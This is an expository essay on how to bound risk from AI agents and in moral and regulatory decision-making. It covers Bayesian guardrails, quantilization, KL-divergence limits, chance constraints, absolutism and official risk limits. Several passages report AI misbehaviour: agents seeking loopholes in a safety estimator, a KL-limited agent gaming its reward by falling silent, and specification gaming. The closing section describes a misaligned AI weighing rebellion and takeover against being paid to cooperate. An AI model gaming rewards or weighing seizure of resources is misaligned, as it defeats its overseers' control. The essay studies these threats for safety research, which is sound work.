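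Finding the cautious theory is harder still, because it may have a low posterior probability. If a guardrail samples theories in proportion to their posteriors, it needs about 600 samples for a 95% chance of drawing one with a posterior of 0.5%. The 2024 paper suggests searching directly for plausible theories that predict a high risk of harm, but its guarantee doesn't apply if the search misses one.

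An agent might also learn to propose actions that the estimator wrongly rates as safe. Extra safety margins would help with ordinary errors, but Bengio and colleagues say that protecting against an agent that looks for loopholes is an open problem.

### Harm in ordinary language

The theorems require harm to be a yes-or-no event, but people write safety rules in ordinary language. The proposal therefore treats the meaning of a rule as also uncertain. If the rover must not damage a scientific site, one interpretation might count tyre tracks as damage and another might not. The guardrail gives each interpretation a probability and can block an action that is harmful under any plausible one.

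Working out which interpretation the operators meant requires evidence about people's intentions, which evidence about the terrain doesn't provide. Labelling enough examples by hand is impractical. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn meanings from how statements in its training data relate to each other, but they present this as an assumption to test. The designers still have to choose the harmful event, and the paper notes that a definition that holds up under strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

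### Caution that blocks everything

A guardrail that uses the worst plausible theory can also prevent the agent from gathering the evidence that would show an action is safe. If the rover crossed the lake bed three times without a crash, the posterior probability of a thin crust would fall from 5% to about 0.3%, below the 0.5% cutoff. But the guardrail blocks the first crossing, so its estimate of the crash risk stays at 60%. Allowing the three crossings as an experiment would be reckless, because if the crust were thin, the rover would have a 94% chance of crashing.

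The problem is worse for theories that predict harm only from actions nobody has tried, as with the pessimistic agent and the unopened valve. Bengio and colleagues give no limit on how much useful activity their guardrail might block. They suggest using a mentor here too, to demonstrate harmless actions.

The 2026 guardrail averages the probability of harm across theories, which blocks fewer actions because an improbable theory has little effect on the result. The average can still bound the true risk, but only if the limit is very strict. If the true theory's posterior is at least 0.5%, the true probability of harm is at most 200 times the average. To guarantee that it is below 5%, the average must be below 0.025%. The lake bed's average of 3.1% is far above that. The operators would do better to look for evidence that doesn't require a crossing, such as a radar scan of the crust.

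## Can risk be limited when nobody can say what counts as harm?

The guardrails in the previous section work only if someone can specify the harmful event. An agent told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash that nobody thought to forbid. But if people already do the task with acceptable results, the operators can limit how far the agent's behavior departs from theirs. The degree of risk is then a measure of that departure, and limiting it also limits harms that nobody has listed.

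In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed a method of this kind called quantilization. The stock market example comes from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work.

### Drawing from the best of a trusted source

Quantilization needs a trusted source of actions, such as a human trader's usual behaviour, and an estimate of how useful each action is. The agent ranks the actions by estimated usefulness and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the source's choices. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the source takes it. If q is 1, the agent imitates the source. As q approaches zero, it always takes the top-ranked action among those the source might take.

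Let D(a) be the probability that the source takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the agent does. The actions the agent keeps have a total probability of q under D, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. (If an action falls across the cutoff, only part of its probability counts.) All other actions get a probability of zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

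Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a) = E_D[c] / q

The proof doesn't depend on what c measures, so the bound covers harms that nobody has described. If c is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of disaster. If the source causes a disaster once in 10,000 choices and q is 1%, the agent's probability of disaster is at most 100 × 0.01% = 1%. It reaches 1% only if every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%, which could happen if the estimate of usefulness scores disasters as successes. If the ranking is unrelated to danger, the probability stays at one in 10,000.

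No other method with the same guarantee can be more useful. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D, and all the harm came from that action, the method would break the bound. Any method with the guarantee must therefore keep the probability of each action a at or below D(a)/q. The most useful way to do that is to give the highest-ranked action its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. The worst case behind CVaR is built the same way, but starting from the bottom of the ranking.

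### Repeating the draw

The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent draws again at every step. Suppose the market crashes only if a trader sells on all five trading days of a week, and a human trader sells each day with probability 10%, independently of the other days. The human then causes a crash once in 100,000 weeks. If selling has the highest estimated profit, an agent that draws from the top tenth of actions each day always sells, so it causes a crash every week. The agent is 10 times as likely as the human to sell each day, which makes a crash 10⁵, or 100,000, times as likely over the week.

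The agent could instead rank whole five-day plans and draw once from the top tenth. No plan then becomes more than ten times as likely as under the source, so the probability of a crash is at most one in 10,000. But the plan is less useful than one built by drawing each day. If each day's usefulness is normally distributed under the source, with a standard deviation of 1 point, drawing from the top tenth every day gains about 8.8 points over the week compared with the source. The total for a whole plan has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24 points, so drawing from the top tenth of plans gains about 3.9 points.

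If harms simply add up from day to day and one day's action doesn't affect the next, daily draws keep the factor at 10. The danger comes from combinations of actions that are each ordinary on their own. Drawing whole plans doesn't remove this danger, because a disaster could still require several plans in a row.

Kosoy extended quantilization to MDPs in 2018. In this version, each state has an unknown penalty, which is never negative, and the harm is the discounted total over the states the agent visits. Let Z(s) be the discounted share of time that the agent's policy spends in state s, and Z₀(s) the trusted policy's share. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state whose share has grown by the largest factor. The agent therefore chooses the policy that maximises

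average reward − η × (the largest value of Z(s) / Z₀(s))

where η is the most harm, measured in points, that the trusted policy might cause on average. For example, if a trusted driver spends 1% of the time in a canyon, a factor of 10 lets the rover spend 10% of its time there. The factor applies to visits over the whole run, so it doesn't multiply from step to step. A computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, and the policy needs to know only the current state, although it may have to randomise.

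This version assumes that the planner knows the MDP and that each harm belongs to a state. To cover the market crash, the state would have to record how many days in a row the agent has sold. Someone would therefore still have to guess which features of the past might matter.

### Limiting the average divergence

Developers of language models use a softer limit. They first train a base model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make its answers score higher, with a penalty for departing from the base model. The usual measure of departure is relative entropy, which machine-learning researchers call KL divergence:

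KL(Q‖D) = Σ Q(a) ln(Q(a) / D(a))

KL divergence from the base model is measured here in nats. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that, under a penalty of β points per nat, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability for an answer with reward r by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, no answer becomes more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the base model.

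A limit on divergence is weaker than quantilization's limit because it applies to an average. A quantilizer with a q of 1% has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and can raise the probability of a one-in-10,000 disaster to at most 1%. Other policies with the same divergence can raise it to 57% by shifting probability to the disastrous action while keeping the relative odds of the other actions the same. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 1% would require a divergence limit of about 0.036 nats. EVaR is more cautious than CVaR for the same reason.

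A finite divergence ensures that anything impossible under the base policy stays impossible. Total variation distance, another common measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event, and limiting it does not ensure this. Under a limit of 1%, the agent can take an action the base policy would never take, up to 1% of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected score. If the highest-scoring behaviour is harmful, the agent makes it as likely as the limit allows.

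### When the base policy is only an imitation

Cohen and colleagues' main argument is that an agent can stay close to a base policy that imitates trusted people and still do things those people never would. A language model, for example, predicts what people would write, and a careful predictor doesn't rule things out merely because it has never seen them. Suppose human operators never press a certain switch. After watching 10,000 of their choices, an imitator might still give the switch a probability of one in 10,000. An agent limited to 9.3 nats of divergence from the imitator could then press it every time, because its divergence would be only 9.2 nats. Its divergence from the humans, who never press the switch, would be infinite.

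Training the imitator better doesn't necessarily help, because training reduces the divergence of the humans from the imitator rather than that of the imitator from the humans. In this example, the divergence that training reduces is already only 0.0001 nats per choice.

Their main theorem applies this to an ideal imitator that predicts using every computable theory of human behaviour, giving shorter theories more weight. Each theory has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the humans will start maximising the agent's reward. No data from before the event can distinguish a theory from its twin. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the twin starts with at least about a millionth of the original theory's weight. Once the event happens, the agent can switch to maximising reward and diverge from the imitator by only about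 14 nats in total, however long it then continues. The agent can therefore get near-optimal reward even if the humans would never behave that way. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A separate program scored how positive each reply sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. The researchers gave the agent a fixed divergence allowance for the whole conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

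With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tended to get an empty reply, which the program rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the remaining allowance. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies and therefore more rewards. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less completely.

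Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared the conversations and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often and the 20-nat agent more often, even though the average divergence per token was lower. A complete change of behaviour can therefore occur even when the divergence per token is low, so developers should look at the total.

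With ten nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave like this, but they didn't measure it. They tested six trained agents, after discarding a seventh that had learned too little, and the bad outcome was rudeness. The test didn't check the theorem's claim that reward-maximising behaviour is usually simple, but it does show that an agent can use a few nats to push an imitator into a simple pattern that the imitator then continues by itself.

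One proposed remedy uses the shortlist of plausible theories from the Bayesian bound. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any shortlisted theory gives it, and uses the leftover probability as its chance of asking a human for help. If the true theory is on the shortlist, a limit on divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the humans, so the agent still can't do anything the humans would never do. However, the agent can still make a disaster that the humans cause occasionally more likely, and nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

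### What the trusted source has to provide

All these limits depend on the source being safe. If the source causes a disaster once in 100 choices, a q of 1% guarantees nothing. Showing with 95% confidence that its disaster rate is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 recorded choices without a disaster. Whoever reviews those records must also be able to recognise a disaster. Harm that takes decades to appear would not be in the records. Safety may also depend on scale, since a sale that is harmless when one trader makes it might cause harm when 10,000 copies of an agent make it at the same moment.

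The bound also requires that hidden effects only do harm. Ryan Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* considers sources whose actions may also have hidden benefits. If these benefits can be arbitrarily large, they can offset equally large harms in the source's average. A quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones, so only plain imitation has a guarantee. If the possible harm has a known maximum and the benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, depending on the numbers.

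Even where quantilization has the best guarantee, the gain may be small. Suppose the source's actions have an average usefulness of 10 points, its best half 13 and its best tenth 16, and the source causes at most 1 point of hidden harm on average. The guaranteed results are

imitation: 10 − 1 = 9

best half: 13 − 2 = 11

best tenth: 16 − 10 = 6

Here the best half gives a modest improvement, and being more selective makes the guarantee worse than imitation's.

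*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed goals. The agents trained only to maximise those goals all scored well on them but badly on the real tasks. One agent was supposed to make a figure hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, so it made the figure lean until it fell over. The quantilizers, neural networks that imitated the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations, did better than the maximisers on all three real tasks.

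The results were less encouraging when quantilizers were compared with plain imitation. In the hopping task, a quantilizer with a q of 1% did much better than an imitator. In the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse. The theory gave quantilization a guarantee only in the pinball game. Carey warns that performance may fall below that guarantee, because a network trained on a few hundred games only approximates the distribution in the proof. A writer for the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, still describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

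## Is a fixed limit on risk a rational rule, and who sets it?

So far we have taken the limit on risk as given. The rover's operators chose 5%, and a planner, shield or guardrail enforced it. Economists and philosophers usually start from expected utility theory, in which the best choice is the option with the highest average utility and there is no fixed limit on risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses the example of a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C would cure it and the other would kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. Expected utility favours drug A, because slightly better skin is not worth an even chance of death. A limit on the chance of death also favours drug A.

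Maximizing expected utility and keeping to a fixed limit on risk can lead to different choices when the risk is small. Suppose drug A always brings relief, and a new drug D cures everyone it doesn't kill. If relief is worth 9 points, a cure 10 and death −10,000, D has the higher expected utility as long as it kills fewer than about 1 patient in 10,000. If the complaint were so painful that a cure was worth 100 points more than relief, that threshold would rise to about 1 in 100. Expected utility allows more risk when the benefit is larger, while a fixed limit stays the same.

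### Where a cut-off breaks the axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. A fixed limit on risk conflicts with two of the axioms.

One common form of continuity requires that preferences between gambles have no sudden jumps. Suppose one plan earns 10 points safely and another earns 20 points, or nothing if the rover crashes. At a 5% chance of a crash, the risky plan averages 19 points, and a rover with a 5% limit takes it. At 5.01% the average has hardly changed, but the limit forbids the risky plan, so there is no level of risk at which the two plans are equally good.

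Independence requires that an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Suppose A and C each earn 10 points with no risk, and B averages 20 points with an 8% risk. Under a 5% limit, the rover has to choose A over B. But the toss between B and C averages 15 points with a 4% risk, so the rover prefers it to the toss between A and C, which violates independence.

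Using the same limit for every mission can also lower the total score. Suppose two missions each have a 5% limit on the risk of a crash, and raising or lowering the limit by one percentage point raises or lowers the score by 2 points on the first mission and 20 on the second. Limits of 4% on the first and 6% on the second would earn 18 more points in total, with the same average number of crashes. An operator who assigned each crash a fixed penalty in points would make this change.

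Defenders of limits can answer that, with a limit, operators don't have to agree on how many points a death or an explosion is worth. This seems a good reason to use a limit, though not a proof that it is the best rule. Another answer is that some harms should not be traded for benefits at all. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) defends a rule of this kind called Filtered Maximization. Each outcome has a "duty value", and the agent discards acts whose expected duty value is too low, then picks the remaining act with the highest expected value. This is close to the constrained planning used for the rover.

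The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a different departure from expected utility in 2013. Her risk-weighted theory uses the same formula as the distortion measures, applied to utilities. For a gamble with two outcomes it is

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to points, an agent accepts the gamble on 20 points over a sure 10 only if the chance of a crash is below about 29%, compared with 50% under expected utility.

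Buchak's agent violates the independence axiom, as the limit does, but has no cut-off if r is smooth. If r stayed at zero until p reached 95%, the agent would value any gamble with more than a 5% chance of a crash as if the crash were certain. Such an r would work much like a limit and need the same defence.

### Two permitted acts and a forbidden pair

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against thresholds without relying on these axioms. They criticize moral absolutism, the view that some kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do.

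In Jackson and Smith's example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot. The absolutist may kill a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person. Suppose each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and the absolutist accepts a risk of up to 5%. Each shot on its own is then permitted, but shooting both is forbidden, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%. Jackson and Smith add that a skilled marksman could hit both with one bullet. That single act would carry a 7.84% risk and so be forbidden, although two separate shots would have the same results.

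The renewal error was a mistake in applying a limit after the operators had already decided what it covered. Here the limit applies to each act, but nothing determines what counts as one act.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, turns this into a theorem about rules that forbid an act purely because of its own risk. No such rule can do all of the following:

- give a verdict on every act
- permit some acts that might violate a moral constraint
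- forbid some acts that are not certain to violate one
- give the same verdict whether someone describes the same conduct as several acts or as one.

The proof also assumes separability, meaning that each feature of an act adds to its moral value independently of the act's other features. Under separability, a series of permitted acts is itself permitted. But the total risk of a long enough series exceeds any threshold, so the rule also forbids the series.

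Lee-Stronach also objects that if the only two options are both above the threshold, such a rule forbids both, even when one is clearly less wrong. An engineer would add a fallback that picks the less dangerous option, but whether an act is permitted would then depend on the other available options as well as its own risk.

### Which replies work

The most obvious reply is to apply the limit to whole sequences of acts. Huemer (2010) objects in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that this would force the courts to close. Suppose the limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 5%, and a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. About 1,000 convictions just below that threshold would use up the limit. Counting each juror's risks separately is no better. A juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence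 might need 99% certainty in the next case, while a new juror would need only 95%.

This objection is strong against a moral rule for a whole life or a whole society. It is weaker against a risk limit for a rover, because the operators can say in advance that the limit covers one mission. They still have to choose that scope, and they need a further limit if they plan a hundred missions.

Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008) answered Jackson and Smith. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch also replied to them that year, arguing that a threshold can work if the prohibition protects individuals. On their view, each skier can object only to the risk that he himself is an innocent victim. That risk is 4% for each skier, whether the marksman fires once or twice.

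Huemer argues that a limit on each person's risk permits far worse things than it forbids. In his example, the limit is 10% and a soldier in a just war has three ways to end it:

- shoot one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent
- bomb a building with 500 people inside, who have a 10% chance of all being innocent and are otherwise all enemy fighters
- have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

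Shooting the one man is the only act that exceeds the limit. Destroying one of the ten cities at random gives each inhabitant of the ten exactly a 10% risk of death, even though a million deaths are certain. The reply also fails if two separate acts endanger the same person. I think it works only with a second limit, on total harm.

Lee-Stronach cites Sergio Tenenbaum and Seth Lazar as defenders who avoid the theorem's conclusion by rejecting separability. Tenenbaum holds that a course of action can have moral features that its individual steps lack, so the series and the steps need not get the same verdict. For example, running a court for a year might raise questions of fairness that no single trial raises. This view is consistent, but its defenders need to explain which features appear at which level. Otherwise they could introduce a new feature whenever the verdicts conflicted.

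Lazar and Lee-Stronach, in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), defend absolutism within ordinary expected utility theory. One way is to cap the value of lesser goods. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as −100 and all trivial pleasures are together worth at most 1. Then no amount of pleasure can justify a risk of killing an innocent person above 1%. Below 1%, the pleasure needed rises steadily with the risk.

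The ceiling also applies to pairs of acts. Suppose two acts each carry a 0.8% risk, which has a disvalue of 0.8, and each would give pleasure worth 0.9 if done alone. Either is acceptable by itself. Together, their risks have a disvalue of about 1.6 and their pleasure can't be worth more than 1, so the pair is unacceptable, however it is divided into acts. Once the agent has done one, the other adds pleasure worth at most 0.1.

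This seems to me the most successful reply, but it depends on a particular view of moral value. Lee-Stronach asks why one person's benefit should count for less because other people have benefited too. He answers that good results lose some or all of their moral value when someone does wrong to get them. Readers who reject that view have little reason to accept the ceiling.

Lee-Stronach's other surviving rule ranks moral considerations in strict order. The agent first respects people's rights as fully as it can, and considers other goods only to break ties. If avoiding a crash ranked first, the rover would never take the short way. The rule gives consistent verdicts because it minimises risk instead of allowing a fixed amount.

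Some philosophers propose ignoring negligible risks. But even with a threshold of one in a million, ignored risks can add up to a substantial one when repeated often enough. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* defends a version that ignores possibilities because they are abnormal, not because their probability is low.

Huemer would give up the cut-off. If a certain violation of a constraint counts against an act with weight W, a probability p of violating it counts with weight p × W. W can be very large, so rights give way only in extreme circumstances, but a large enough benefit always outweighs it. An absolutist will regard this as abandoning the constraint.

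### When free information lowers the payoff

A person who maximises expected utility never does worse on average by receiving free information, since they can always ignore it. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, found that a person who follows a chance constraint can do worse on average by receiving it.

Suppose an action yields a reward of 10 and fails with probability 4%, the alternative yields none, and the limit on the probability of failure is 5%. The agent takes the action. Now suppose a free test can show whether the chance of failure in this case is 0% or 8%, with each result equally likely. If the limit applies after the test, the agent acts only when the result is 0%. Its average reward falls from 10 to 5, so the test seems to have made the agent worse off.

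If the limit covers the whole policy, the agent can act after either result. The overall risk is still 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 8% = 4%, and the payoff is still 10. In general, any policy available without the test is still available with it, so the test can't leave the agent worse off. But the agent must sometimes act when it knows that the risk is 8%. The original plan then conflicts with a fresh calculation, as it did with CVaR.

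In Blau's dilemma, information has negative value, and perfect information is worse than partial information. Suppose an action fails in 4% of cases but pays 10 even then, because the payoff doesn't include the harm. A test that detects half of the failures in advance stops the agent in 2% of all cases and lowers the expected payoff to 9.8. A perfect test stops the agent in 4% of cases and lowers it to 9.6. The perfect test prevents every failure and looks worse only because the payoff doesn't count the harm it prevents.

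A penalty for failure removes the anomaly. If a failure deducts 200 points, the action has an expected value of 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 2 points without the original test. With the test, the agent acts only after a result of 0% and averages 5 points, so the test adds 3 points.

The exchange that followed lasted more than a decade. Charnes and Cooper (1975), who had introduced chance-constrained programming in the 1950s, described the dilemma as something Blau believed he had found. Andrew Hogan, James Morris and Howard Thompson published a critique in 1981. Charnes and Cooper (1983), in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, said that the critique's simple example was itself wrong. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, called this issue tangential and stood by their conclusions.

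In 1985 R. Jagannathan added a utility function to the problem, and information no longer had negative value. LaValle (1987) answered that the version with a utility function is not equivalent to the original problem, so it doesn't refute Blau's example. Nau used a numerical example in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)* to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. LaValle's point seems right to me, because replacing the limit with a utility function avoids the dilemma without showing that limits are free of it.

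Applying the limit to the whole policy avoids it, but may be unfair if each case involves a different person. A patient whose test shows an 8% risk is not helped by another patient's 0% risk. A hospital might therefore apply the limit after the test and accept the lower payoff. It would then have a reason not to test, because every untested patient has a 4% risk, which is within the limit. Operators who apply the limit after the test should therefore also make the test compulsory.

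### Where official limits come from

Engineers used safety margins long before they calculated probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, builders commonly make bridges strong enough to carry two or three times the highest load they expect. Food regulators traditionally set the highest permitted dose of a substance at a hundredth of the highest dose that had no visible ill effect on laboratory animals. Such margins also give some protection against dangers whose probability nobody can estimate.

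The nuclear industry did much to make numerical risk standard. The encyclopedia traces the use of "risk" for probability multiplied by severity to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power. Regulators now publish numbers in several different units:

| Source | Level | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| UK Health and Safety Executive, 2001 guidance | 1 in 1,000 per year | a worker's risk of death, upper limit of what is tolerable |
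| The same guidance | 1 in 10,000 per year | the same limit for a member of the public |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | damage to a reactor's core, a benchmark |
| US and European aviation authorities | about 1 in a billion per flight hour | each type of failure that would be catastrophic |

The units of a risk limit matter as much as the number. A worker who faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year has about a 3.9% chance of dying from it over a 40-year career. If 400 reactors each exactly met the American benchmark, they would average one damaged core every 25 years.

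Regulators derived the aviation figure by dividing up a total risk budget, which they based on past experience rather than on a theory of how much risk is rational. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore set a target of one accident per ten million flight hours for all such failures combined. They then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure, and gave each an equal share of the target.

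Limits on individual risk alone would permit Huemer's random missile, so some regulators also set societal limits on accidents that kill many people at once. Under the British guidance, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

British practice also combines an upper limit with a comparison of costs and benefits. Below the limit, a company must still reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At about one in a million per year, the regulator considers the risk broadly acceptable and usually asks for no further action. Requiring reductions below the limit avoids a fault of using a limit alone, which gives nobody a reason to reduce a risk from 4.9% to 1% even when doing so would cost almost nothing.

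Critics question whether any level of risk is acceptable in itself. Baruch Fischhoff and co-authors argued in 1981 that people accept a risk as part of an option, which they also judge by its benefits, costs and alternatives. A 1 in 10,000 risk may be reasonable for a life-saving operation but outrageous for a new food colouring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics argue that risk assessments contain hidden values that lead to too much risk, while others want more weight given to justice, human rights and future generations. A single number also doesn't show whether the people who bear the risk benefit from it or agreed to it.

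Someone must also decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, because a limit of one in a million doesn't determine which side has to prove its case. Scientists usually demand strong evidence before they conclude that an effect exists. But the encyclopedia points out that if an airline suspects a serious engine defect, it is better to delay the flight and find nothing wrong than to wait for proof.

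### Agents that take risks for other people

An AI agent that books travel or manages savings takes risks with someone else's money, and people differ widely in how much risk they want. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a set of three papers from Rethink Priorities, examines whose attitude to risk the agent should follow. Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán wrote the papers with funding from OpenAI.

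It offers two models of the relationship between agent and user. A proxy represents the user, so it should learn the user's attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the attitude to risk, and users choose the tool that suits them, as an investor picks a cautious or an adventurous fund.

A proxy needs good information about its user. Rethink Priorities considers three ways to supply it: having the agent imitate the user's choices, describing the user's attitude in a prompt, and fitting a model of the user's preferences. It judges some methods of collecting the data to be much more reliable than others.

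A reckless agent can expose its developers to legal, reputational and moral liability, so they may restrict the attitudes to risk that users can choose. A natural way to combine users' attitudes with developers' limits is to apply the user's attitude to losses that fall on the user, and a fixed limit to harm to other people. A user who can consent to a 10% chance of losing their own savings can't accept that risk on a stranger's behalf.

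### Aversion instead of a cap

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AI systems averse to risk instead of imposing an external limit. An AI with goals its developers did not intend might try to seize control of resources. To guard against this, developers would pay such a system to cooperate and train it so that extra resources matter less and less to it.

An AI that simply maximises its expected resources would be very expensive to pay. If it thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and was certain of being paid for cooperating, it would want more than half the universe. Forethought instead recommends the utility function

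u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets its caution. It gives the same choices as entropic risk. With α = 0.01, utility is already 0.98 at $400 and can never exceed 1, so the universe is worth barely more than $400.

Suppose the AI gives rebellion a 50% chance of success, and gives the developers a 51% chance of keeping their promise to pay x dollars. If failure and a broken promise both leave it with nothing, it cooperates when

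0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

This holds for any payment above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is about 10 cents a day. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the payment would be about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Forethought still considers affordable for very capable systems.

Entropic risk ignores wealth, which is an advantage here because the AI doesn't become bolder as its payments accumulate, though it was a drawback for a gambler close to ruin. But an AI can also be too cautious. With α above about 0.07, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Its risk aversion applies to its own resources, so it doesn't by itself prevent a theft that is almost sure to succeed.

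Unlike a risk limit, this method puts no cap on the probability of a rebellion. In the example, the AI would rebel if offered only $100. If it thought it had a 52% chance of succeeding in a rebellion and only a 51% chance of being paid, no sum would be enough. Forethought accepts that the method would fail with an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of success, and intends it for earlier systems, as one line of defence among several. The method also depends on whether training can produce the aversion. Forethought is cautiously optimistic that it can, since a wide range of values for α would work and developers can easily tell which choices to reward.
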